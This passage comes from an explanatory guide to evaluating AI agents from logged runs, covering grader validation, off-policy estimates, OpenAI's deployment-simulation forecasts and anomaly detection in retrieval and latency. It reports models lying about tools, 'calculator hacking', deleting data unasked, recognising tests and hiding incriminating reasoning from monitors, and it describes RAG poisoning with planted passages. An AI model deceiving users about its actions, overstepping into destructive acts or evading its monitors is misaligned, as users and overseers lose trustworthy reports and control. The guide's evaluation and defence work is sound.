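Other evidence is more favourable to model graders. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 agreed with a person on about 96% of 941 decisions, with a kappa of 0.90 to 0.91. Two runs of the grader disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the person. Agreement seems to depend heavily on how difficult the question is. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found strong agreement between models and people on checks such as which files a coding agent had read, but the models struggled to judge whether an agent had followed its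 instructions over a long log.

The shop can therefore give its model grader narrow tasks, such as extracting the amount that the agent promised the customer. A rule could then compare that amount with the payment. For the refund run, the rule would compare 48.20 from the message with 48,213 from the payment record.

### Checking the grader against people

The amount of checking depends on what the shop wants to know. If it is looking for wrong refunds to recover the money, a grader that flags too much is acceptable, because someone spends only a minute on a false alarm, while a miss may cost thousands of dollars. If the shop wants to report how often its agent fails, false alarms and misses both distort the rate.

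Kirgis and colleagues recommend writing precise grading instructions, refining them on example runs, and then testing them against human labels on runs not used to write or refine them. Their airline study shows why people need to check the results. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks as faulty, including 23 of the 25 the researchers had identified, but the other 12 flags were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the 25.

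*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) set two requirements for a grader in advance. Its kappa had to be at least 0.70, and people could reject no more than 15% of the statements it labelled as lies. It had to meet both on 30 items used during development and on another 30 that people labelled only after the researchers had fixed the grading prompt. GPT-5.1 passed with a combined kappa of 0.815. Sixty items are enough to rule out a poor grader but too few to measure how often a grader misses rare failures.

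Reviewers need to check a random sample of the runs that the grader passes, as well as the runs it fails, because most of the real failures can be among the passes. Suppose a grader fails 200 of the shop's 10,000 runs and makes mistakes at the rates found in *ShellBench*, where people rejected 20% of the fail verdicts and 6.1% of the pass verdicts. About 160 of the 200 failed runs would be real failures, but so would about 600 of the 9,800 passed runs.

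Human labels aren't always reliable either. In Im's study, the runs were judged by Im and a colleague at the same organisation. They initially agreed on 84% of runs when judging whether the agent had handled the request correctly, but on only 65% when judging whether it had followed the policy. After they clarified the policy criterion and judged compliance again, agreement rose to 74%, with a kappa of 0.31. When a model and a person disagree on such a question, the question itself may be unclear.

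The grader must also receive the relevant evidence. In Im's study, a model that checked actions before the agent carried them out rejected a valid order change five times. The model saw only the first 800 characters of each message, and the order status began at character 950. A shop that shortens its logs before grading could get the same kind of error in the grades of thousands of old runs.

### Freezing the grader before comparing periods

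If the grader changes between August and September, the shop can't tell whether a change in the failure rate comes from the agent. In this invented example, the new grader is stricter:

| | August runs failed | September runs failed |
|---|---|---|
| Old grader | 2.0% | Not graded |
| New grader | 3.9% | 4.1% |

Grading both months with the new grader shows almost no change in failures from August to September, whereas comparing the old August figure with the September one suggests that they doubled. The shop can grade the August runs again only if it still has them in full.

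Freezing a grader means keeping everything that affects its verdicts the same: the rules or prompt, the model version and settings, the parts of the log it receives, and how it resolves ties. For example, Im's small model graded each run twice and passed it if the verdicts differed. Kirgis and colleagues recommend logging the grader's input, instructions and decision with the run, so that someone can later check the verdict too.

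A hosted model may change even if the shop changes nothing, so Norman and colleagues treat their results as a snapshot from March and April 2026. The shop can keep a few hundred runs with human labels and grade them again each month. If many verdicts on these runs change, the grader has drifted and the monthly rates are no longer comparable. Running an open model on the shop's machines avoids this problem.

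### Estimating a new decision rule from old outcomes

Re-grading changes the verdict on what the agent did. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, again using only old runs. The "policy" here is the rule by which an agent chooses actions, not the shop's refund policy. The method gives more weight to logged actions that the new rule would choose more often and less weight to those it would choose less often:

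```
estimate = (1/n) * sum over i of [p_new(a_i | x_i) / p_old(a_i | x_i)] * r_i
```

For each of the n logged decisions, x_i is the situation, a_i is the action the agent took, and r_i is the outcome. The ratio is the probability of that action under the new rule divided by its probability under the old one.

Suppose the shop's agent handled 100 cases of broken kettles by choosing a refund or store credit at random, each with probability 0.5. The shop wants to know how many customers would be satisfied if the agent chose refunds 80% of the time.

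| Action | Cases | Satisfied customers | Old probability | New probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 50 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Store credit | 50 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Under the old rule, 60% of the customers were satisfied. The estimate for the new rule is (40 × 1.6 + 20 × 0.4) / 100, or 72%, and the shop didn't have to try the rule on anyone.

This works only if the log records the correct probabilities for the old rule's actions, and the old rule had some chance of taking each action the new one might take. If the agent never offered a replacement kettle, weighting the logged runs can't show how customers would respond to one. The estimate would also be wrong if staff had quietly steered angry customers towards refunds, because the true probabilities would then differ from the recorded 0.5.

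Long runs cause a more serious problem, because the weight of a whole run is the product of the ratios at every step. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each of 20 steps. The old rule gives each action a probability of 0.5, and the new rule gives them 0.75 and 0.25, so the ratio at each step is either 1.5 or 0.5. The weight of a run can then range from less than one millionth (0.5^20) to about 3,300 (1.5^20).

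A few runs then dominate the estimate. In this example, the average squared weight is 1.25^20, or about 87, so 1,000 logged runs provide roughly as much information as 12 unweighted ones. The shop could make the estimate steadier by capping the weights at, say, 10, but this would bias it because the capped runs are the ones most typical of the new rule.

The shop couldn't calculate the weights for most agents. The record of the refund run includes the model's temperature but not the probability that the model would request $48,213. That probability is the product of the probabilities of every token in the response, and most of the providers in Norman and colleagues' study don't reveal token probabilities. If the agent ran at temperature zero, the old rule effectively gave every other response a probability of zero, so the log contains no other responses to reweight.

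Off-policy evaluation is more practical for a single choice that the harness makes, such as whether to send a refund request to the agent or to a member of staff. The harness can make that choice at random and log the probability of each option. To estimate how a new model or new instructions would change what the agent writes, the shop has to generate new responses from the recorded contexts.

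## Testing a new model on past conversations

Before the shop replaces the model behind its agent, it can send recorded contexts to the new model and count the mistakes in the responses. OpenAI does this with ChatGPT conversations before it releases a model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call the method deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) and compare its forecasts with what happened after release. They work at OpenAI, so the company was testing its own method on its own models.

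### The five steps

1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message, which is the prefix, and removes everything after it.
2. The candidate model writes the next response to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Software audits the new responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before.
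4. The team adds any new kinds to its list and freezes a grader for each one. The share of responses that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the two rates.

Deployment simulation sends the model many different contexts, once each, whereas the re-runs of c2 repeated a single context. The simulation therefore estimates how often a mistake occurs across everything the model handles.

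Let X be the candidate model, Y the current one and c a category of misbehavior. The method then involves two rates:

```
simulated rate  r_c(X → Y) = share of responses in category c
                             when X answers prefixes from Y's conversations
realised rate   r_c(X)     = share of responses in category c
                             when X is in use
```

The arrow points from the model that writes the response to the source of the prefixes. For the shop, c might be "the refund amount equals the order number". If c is true of 2 of the new model's 20,000 responses to old contexts, the simulated rate is 10 per 100,000, which is also the forecast of the realised rate.

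### How the forecasts compared with real rates

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations across four deployments, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last response in each conversation.

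They compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumes each rate will stay the same as with the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. This second forecast covers only nine categories of disallowed content, which gives 27 category-release pairs across three releases. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall.

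| Change in the real rate | Deployment simulation | Challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Less than 1.5-fold | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

The simulation's only miss among the large changes was sexual content in GPT-5.2. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall, but it rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 responses. Three of the six misses for the challenging prompts were ties on extremism, because no model had produced extremist content on that test. For small changes, neither method did much better than chance.

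Across 60 pairs of category and release, this time including deception, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some categories are more than a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets the common and rare ones roughly right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation with the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

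Individual forecasts varied a lot in quality. These are some of the rates per 100,000 responses:

| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that this behavior would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The largest error from assuming that rates would stay the same was about fivefold.

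Calculator hacking is also the best evidence for the third step, the audit. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found it when they later audited a simulated deployment of that model. It was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic from the four deployments. Finding one fairly common behavior in hindsight is weak evidence of how many others such an audit would miss.

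The formal test scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real count:

```
score = -(K * log(p) + (N - K) * log(1 - p)) / N
```

Here p is the forecast rate and K is the number of flagged responses among N. A lower score is better. The simulation scored better than the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. A few common categories largely determine this average. If the category for fabricated facts were left out, the simulation would have had the better average, and if the category for lying about tools were left out, it would have been much further behind.

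Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. They found and corrected two errors in the baselines after looking at those rates. In the table, p is the probability of an advantage at least as large as the observed one if neither method were better.

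| Forecasts | Against no change | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, before seeing the real rates | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| 20 April, with corrected baselines | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The forecasts made before release, which a launch decision would rely on, didn't clearly beat either baseline. The final result against the challenging prompts has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the paper doesn't present it as confirmatory, because the corrections were made after the outcomes had been seen.

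The study attributes the weak overall result partly to GPT-5.4 behaving much like GPT-5.2 in many categories. The simulation came closer to the actual rate than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and in three of the other nine. However, selecting categories that changed puts the no-change forecast at a disadvantage, and nobody knows before release which categories will change. The simulation seems most useful for warning of large changes, which a team can then investigate by reading the flagged responses.

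### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users send the new model different messages, or because the simulation doesn't behave like the real product. A third rate separates the two. After release, the team takes prefixes from X's own conversations and has X answer them again in the simulation, which gives r(X → X). Leaving out the category for brevity:

```
prefix error       =  r(X → Y) / r(X → X)
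environment error  =  r(X → X) / r(X)
full error         =  r(X → Y) / r(X)  =  prefix error * environment error
```

The prefix error is the difference between two simulated rates with the same model and environment but different conversations. The environment error is the difference between simulation and reality on the same kind of conversations.

Suppose the shop's new model gets 4 refunds per 1,000 wrong on old contexts, 5 per 1,000 on its own contexts in the simulation, and 10 per 1,000 in real use. The prefix error is 4/5 = 0.8 and the environment error is 5/10 = 0.5, so the forecast from old contexts is 0.4 times the real rate. If the environment error had been 1.25, the two errors would have cancelled out and the forecast would have been right by luck.

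For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the responses with different software from the one that serves ChatGPT, a difference they have since removed. This is encouraging because a developer can fix its own software but can't control what users will write. However, the study doesn't confirm the suspicion by repeating the GPT-5.4 forecasts with the corrected software.

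The age of the prefixes also matters. In the typical category, misbehavior rates varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's standing instructions during these periods, so the users may not have caused all of this variation. The researchers sampled from a long period and now think that the most recent conversations might have worked better.

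A developer can't measure r(X → X) before release, but it can simulate the current model on that model's own past conversations and compare the simulated rates with the real ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, includes such a check on GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. The shop could run the same check with little effort. If its current model gets many more refunds wrong in real use than in the simulation, the forecast for the new model will probably be too low as well.

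### Whether the model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. OpenAI reports that this has already affected the results of alignment evaluations. Recorded conversations should help, because real people wrote the messages.

To measure the effect, Williams and colleagues compared real GPT-5.2 conversations, simulated ones and several traditional evaluations. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each conversation as real use or a test. Other monitors checked the model's reasoning, one for statements that the conversation was an alignment test and another for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

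| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Metagaming in the reasoning | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |
| States that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |

The traditional evaluations were easy to spot from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. Some real conversations also looked like tests, often because a user was trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

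This is strong evidence that recorded conversations look more natural than written tests. But GPT-5.2 was answering prefixes from its own earlier conversations. In an actual forecast, an older model wrote the previous replies, and the comparison didn't test whether the new model would detect the difference in style.

### Simulating the tools of an agent

A chat response is a single piece of text, but an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers. The log has results only for the old model's calls, and running the tools live for the new model could cause the harm that the forecast is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' results.

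They tried this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used the Codex coding agent with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 took over after the last user message, and GPT-5.4 played the part of the tools. This tool simulator could use four sources of information:

- The original run. If the new model made the same call as the old one, the simulator could return the same result. It could also repeat temporary failures, which matter because unexpected errors often lead agents to misbehave.
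- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container. The simulator could execute commands there if they needed nothing from outside.
- A database of tool calls and results from other runs, which showed what a given tool usually returns.
- Read-only access to network services.

To test realism, the researchers gave another instance of GPT-5.4 the beginning of a run with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had it pick the real one. The model picked wrongly 11.6% of the time when the ending was simulated without the extra information. With all of the information, the error rate was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Every source of information they tested improved realism on its own, and the improvements added up.

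The score depends on the judge. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as both the simulated agent and the judge, and the simulated endings won 42% of the time. A convincing simulated result can also be wrong. Suppose the shop's new model checks whether the kettle has been returned, which the old model never did. The simulator has no recorded answer, so it might invent a plausible one, such as that the kettle arrived on Tuesday. If the kettle is still at the customer's house, the new model will base its next decision on false information.

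Forecasting depends more on whether the simulation produces the right rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.4 repeated its own Codex runs with simulated tools, its misbehavior rates were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. The information that makes the tools realistic helps most in this case, because a model repeating its own work tends to make similar tool calls. The original run is less useful when a new model takes a very different path.

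The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more severity 3 actions than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' use of the model. Some of the prefixes came from an early version of Sol already in use at the company, which made the forecast easier than one for a completely new model.

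### Starting from public conversations

Outside researchers can't use ChatGPT's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the users agreed to the release of their anonymized chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final responses for 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with the real ChatGPT rates.

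Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT data. For a given category, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They are too unreliable to settle a close comparison.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Old conversations can also reveal a new model's particular faults. WildChat messages triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the behavior didn't exist when people wrote them.

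An outside evaluator usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behavior only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as a fact, grew about threefold. A grader that sees only the confident answer can hardly tell that the model was unsure.

Tests on WildChat are least accurate for the behaviors that matter most for agents. In six categories related to agents' work, such as lying about tools or promising to continue in the background, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Around two thirds of the sampled conversations contained no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. A public collection of agent runs would be more useful, but it would have to include tool results and file states, which are harder to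 anonymize than a chat.

Researchers can also use the public data to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected responses to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models by four developers, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each response was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. The two sets of scores ranked these models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97. This might mean that everyday conversations show how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest a more mundane explanation, that ordinary faults such as made-up facts determine much of the Petri score.

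The judge may also favour models from its own developer. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too, so a judge from another company would have been a better check.

An outsider can carry out the first four steps with WildChat. The fifth requires the real rates, which only the developer has.

### What past conversations miss

Very rare acts are unlikely to appear in the sample. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Comparing models takes even more data. Suppose the shop's old and new models answer the same 20,000 contexts, and the old one puts the order number in the amount field six times and the new one twice. If both models were equally prone to this error, a difference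 at least that large would still arise 29% of the time.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose 1% of the shop's contexts involve refunds above 1,000 dollars. The shop tests 10,000 of these and 10,000 others, and finds 20 mistakes in the first group and none in the second. The estimated overall rate is 0.01 × 20/10,000, or 2 per 100,000. A simple random sample of 20,000 would probably have found none of these mistakes. However, finding no mistakes in the second group is compatible with a rate of up to 30 per 100,000 in that group. The approach therefore works only if the shop already knows which contexts are risky.

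The method also stops after one response. If the new model asks the customer whether she would prefer a replacement kettle, the simulation ends before she can answer or the model can issue a refund. A model that asks more questions could therefore look safer than it is. Simulating her reply would let the run continue, but that reply would also be invented. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their estimates. Those estimates were for chat, and the result may not apply to agents, where a harmful act can depend on several earlier steps.

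Users change their behavior when a model improves. If the new agent can also rebook deliveries, customers will ask it to, and the old conversations contain no such requests. The prefix error for GPT-5.4 was moderate, but GPT-5.2 was a similar product. The paper warns that its results don't show how well the method would work if a model's capabilities suddenly expanded.

The ChatGPT experiments excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with attached files, and all traffic through the API, which other companies' software uses to reach the models. If the shop's agent ran on an OpenAI model through the API, none of its runs would be in the sample. The comparison after release used the same exclusions, so a good match there is not evidence about the excluded traffic.

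Consent is one reason for these gaps. OpenAI used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models, and it removed identifying information automatically. People who refuse may use ChatGPT for more sensitive matters, so excluding them probably makes the sample less representative. Removing identifying information may also mislead both the model and the grader. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the simulation predicted more fabricated facts, but OpenAI suspected that removing personal details had caused false alarms. The shop would face the same problem if it replaced a customer's address in the context and the grader then marked the address in the response as invented.

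### Later forecasts and outside checks

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts with its models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted about as much disallowed content overall as with GPT-5.5. It expected sexual content to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses and bad responses about mental health to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. The company compared two simulations, rather than a simulation with real rates, so that errors affecting both would largely cancel out. It didn't adjust its significance test for the number of categories, and at the threshold it used, about one in ten comparisons would look significant by chance.

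The fifth step has proved difficult to keep up. By the time of the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with the real rates. The GPT-5.5 card forecast harassment in 56 of every 100,000 responses, and the GPT-5.6 card forecast 8.6 for Sol. Yet the later card found no significant difference in harassment between the two models, so most of the drop probably came from changes in the measurement. To avoid this problem, a developer would have to keep the old simulation and graders running until it had checked the old forecasts.

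OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI's graders for Sol relied on the model's reasoning to identify misaligned behavior. If the graders for Astra did too, some of the drop in flags could come from misbehavior that they missed. Comparing the flags with actions alone, such as deleting files or copying passwords, would help to distinguish missed misbehavior from a real improvement.

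Outside commentators haven't tested the forecasts. In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on the system card, thezvi welcomes the greater attention to real traffic, since what a model typically does matters more there than whether someone can trick it into a hateful sentence. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes the study and its limits but reports no independent test. OpenAI registered the GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly, so anyone can check what it predicted and when. To check the real rates, an outsider would need access to the conversations or to an auditor who can read them.

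## Anomaly signals in numbers: retrieval scores and latency

Deployment simulation forecasts how often known kinds of mistake will occur. Once the new model is in use, the shop can also search its logs for unusual runs, including ones that no grader covers. A statistical anomaly is a value that is rare in the baseline of comparable past runs. If only one in 5,000 earlier model calls took six seconds or longer, another six-second call is an anomaly.

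An anomaly isn't necessarily an error or a forbidden act. The refund of 48,213 dollars was an error, but it broke no rule, because rule 12 allowed the agent to refund any amount. The amount was an anomaly, but the retrieval scores and response times were ordinary. Forbidden acts can also be common. If the agent wrongly refunds postage on every order, the baseline fills with postage refunds and none of them looks rare. Wang and colleagues distinguish anomaly detection, which finds departures from normal or expected behavior, from diagnosing a failure that someone has already observed.

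### How a retrieval score arises

Many search components use an embedding model, which converts a text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The shop embeds its policy passages in advance and stores the vectors in an index. When a customer's message arrives, the search component embeds it too and searches the index for the passages with the closest vectors. The usual score is cosine similarity, which for vectors of length 1 is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. For example, a message at (0.6, 0.8) and a passage at (0.8, 0.6) score 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.

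BM25, an older search method, scores a passage by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. A re-ranker is a model that reads the query together with each passage and assigns the passage a new score. These methods use different scales, so a score means little unless the log also records which method produced it.

A retrieval score measures how closely a passage resembles the query, not whether the passage is correct or still in force. A withdrawn refund policy can therefore score as high as the current one.

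### Spread within one query

Suppose the shop's search component returns five passages for each of two customer messages:

| | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message | 0.83, 0.81, 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 | 0.802 | 0.017 |
| Second message | 0.91, 0.52, 0.50, 0.49, 0.48 | 0.580 | 0.166 |

The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared difference from the mean. For the second message, the differences are 0.33, −0.06, −0.08, −0.09 and −0.10. Their squares average 0.0274, and the square root of that is 0.166. The spread is almost ten times as large as for the first message, but either value could come from a good search or a bad one:

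| | Harmless explanation | Harmful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High spread | One passage answers the question and the other four are filler | An attacker planted one passage that closely matches the question |
| Low spread | Five passages all cover the customer's problem | Five passages are equally useless, such as copies of a withdrawn policy |

The spread also doesn't show how high the scores are. If each of the first message's scores were 0.40 lower, the standard deviation would still be 0.017, so the shop should look at the top score as well.

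In *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026) tested how well such numbers predict the quality of an answer. They had a small model, Llama-3-8B, answer 3,610 questions with two retrieved Wikipedia passages each, then calculated the rank correlation between each predictor and answer quality. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictor ranked the answers perfectly, and 0 that it was no help.

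| Predictor | BM25 | BM25 with re-ranker | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of scores | 0.06 | −0.13 | 0.12 |
| Top score | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| All predictors combined | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

The spread is almost useless by itself, and with the re-ranker, answers were slightly worse when the spread was larger. The study's measure of spread also takes the words of the query into account, so a plain standard deviation might perform slightly better or worse. The combined predictor is more useful, but it needs the answer's token probabilities, which many providers don't reveal. With embedding search, the predictors based on retrieval alone became less accurate as the number of passages rose from two to ten.

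Agents that decide for themselves when to search give similar results. In *Am I on the Right Track?* (2025), Tian, Fang and colleagues tested two such agents with three search methods. The correlation between the spread of scores in an agent's first search and the quality of its final answer ranged from 0.01 to 0.24. In five of the six combinations of agent and search method, the number of searches predicted answer quality better than any score-based or embedding-based predictor. Answers tended to be worse when the agent had searched more times, with correlations from −0.11 to −0.32. Counting searches is also easier than analysing scores, so the shop might start there.

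The predicted quality of the retrieved passages generally fell from one search to the next. The researchers suspect this is because easy questions need only one or two searches, so the later searches are for difficult ones. The shop should therefore compare an agent's third search with third searches from earlier runs, or it will flag many long runs just for being long.

### Planted passages

An attacker who can edit the shop's help pages might plant a passage that tells the agent to refund double the price of broken kettles. The search component will retrieve the passage only if it resembles what customers write. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) therefore detects planted texts by flagging passages whose similarity to the query is above a high percentile. A threshold at the 95th percentile of ordinary scores would also flag about one ordinary passage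 in 20. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) warns that a detector based only on embeddings can confuse planted passages with relevant ones, because both are close to the query.

If the attacker plants several passages, the spread may be low instead. *GuardRAG* (2026) examined 900 cases with coordinated planted passages, and in 896 of them the planted passages were closer to one another than to the genuine ones. Passages with nearly identical vectors get nearly identical scores for any query, so five planted passages could easily produce the first message's spread of 0.017.

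A small change to a genuine passage is harder to notice. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) describes a detector that checks each passage for suspicious wording, odd formatting and contradictions, then weights the results by retrieval score. The passage that scored 0.91 would count for 31% of the verdict on the second message. By design, these checks don't cover attacks that change one value and leave the rest of the text alone. If someone changed "refunds above 500 dollars need approval" to 5,000 dollars, the retrieval score would probably barely change. The shop would do better to compare the hash of each retrieved passage with the hash of the approved version.

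The following query lists recent searches with the widest spread first, so that someone can read the passages:

```
SELECT query_id,
       MAX(score)        AS top_score,
       STDDEV_POP(score) AS spread
FROM retrieval
WHERE result_number <= 5
  AND index_version = 31
GROUP BY query_id
ORDER BY spread DESC
LIMIT 20;
```

It works only if the log holds the scores of all five passages, including any that the harness left out of the context. In PostgreSQL, the `STDDEV` function divides by four instead of five and would give 0.185 for the second message, so the shop should use the same function for the baseline and the new searches.

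### Drift across runs

Drift is a change in scores from one period to another. Suppose the shop's median top score falls from 0.82 in August to 0.71 in September, while the typical spread stays at 0.02. A check on spread would not detect the drop. Customers may have started asking about something the policy doesn't cover, someone may have deleted an important passage, or the shop may have changed its embedding model.

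To tell these apart, the shop can run the same 50 test questions through the search component every night. If the test scores are stable while the scores for customers' questions fall, the customers' questions have changed. If both fall, the cause is in the index or the embedding model.

A new embedding model changes every score at once. *Standardized Tolerance for Adaptive Reuse and Repair* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that vectors from two models can differ in their number of dimensions and in the scale of their distances, so the raw distances can't be compared directly. A score of 0.71 from the new model may be a closer match than 0.82 from the old one. In an experiment in *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), upgrading the embedding model raised the share of relevant passages found among the top ten results from about 83% to 88%. A shop that made this upgrade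 but kept its old baseline could get an alarm for every search, even though its searches had improved.

Some shortcuts during an upgrade make retrieval worse. Converting all the passages to new vectors takes a lot of computation, so some systems keep the old vectors and use an adapter to translate each new query into the old model's format. For the same pair of models, Zhao and colleagues found that the best of five kinds of adapter achieved only 64% of the new model's recall, whereas staying with the old model would have kept 94.7%.

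Reusing parts of the old index can also make searches miss some of the closest passages. Many indexes link each passage to its neighbours so that a search can follow the links instead of scoring every passage. Ma and colleagues moved an index of a million passages to a new embedding model. Searches found 99.8% of the ten closest passages when the links were newly built, but between 75.5% and 99.4%, depending on the old model, when the links were copied from the old index.

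This kind of loss may not show up in the scores. If the search misses a passage that would have scored 0.83 and returns the next one at 0.81, the log looks normal. The nightly test should therefore check which passages the search returns as well as their scores.

### A robust score for latency

Latency is the time from sending a request to receiving the complete response. The usual way to judge whether a call was slow is a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the call and the mean. But one extreme value in the baseline distorts both the mean and the standard deviation. A robust score uses medians instead:

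```
MAD          = median of |past value - median|
robust score = 0.6745 * (value - median) / MAD
```

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. Suppose five past calls took 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 seconds. The median is 1.2. The distances from it are 0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and their median, the MAD, is 0.1. A new call that takes 6 seconds scores 0.6745 × 4.8 / 0.1, or about 32, far above the usual threshold of 3.5. In normally distributed data, the MAD is about 0.6745 standard deviations, so multiplying by 0.6745 puts the score on roughly the same scale as a z-score.

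If the baseline already contains a slow call, so that the last of the five values is 6.0 instead of 1.4, the median and the MAD stay the same, and another 6-second call still scores 32. But the mean rises to 2.16 and the standard deviation to 2.15, so the new call's z-score is only 1.8, and a team using z-scores would probably dismiss it.

The robust score can fail too, because the MAD is zero if more than half of the past values are identical. This could easily happen with the shop's refund record, which rounds times to whole seconds, so the shop should log milliseconds.

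Response times are also lopsided, because a call can take arbitrarily long but can't take less than zero seconds. If the median were 1.2 seconds and the MAD 0.3, even a call that took zero seconds would score only −2.7, so the shop would never notice a suspiciously fast one. Taking the logarithm of each time before computing the score solves this. The 6-second call from the first example then scores about 14, still far above the threshold. *LatencyPrism* (2026), a system for finding the causes of delays on servers that run models, log-transforms its measurements of resource use for a similar reason.

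### Correcting for ordinary causes of delay

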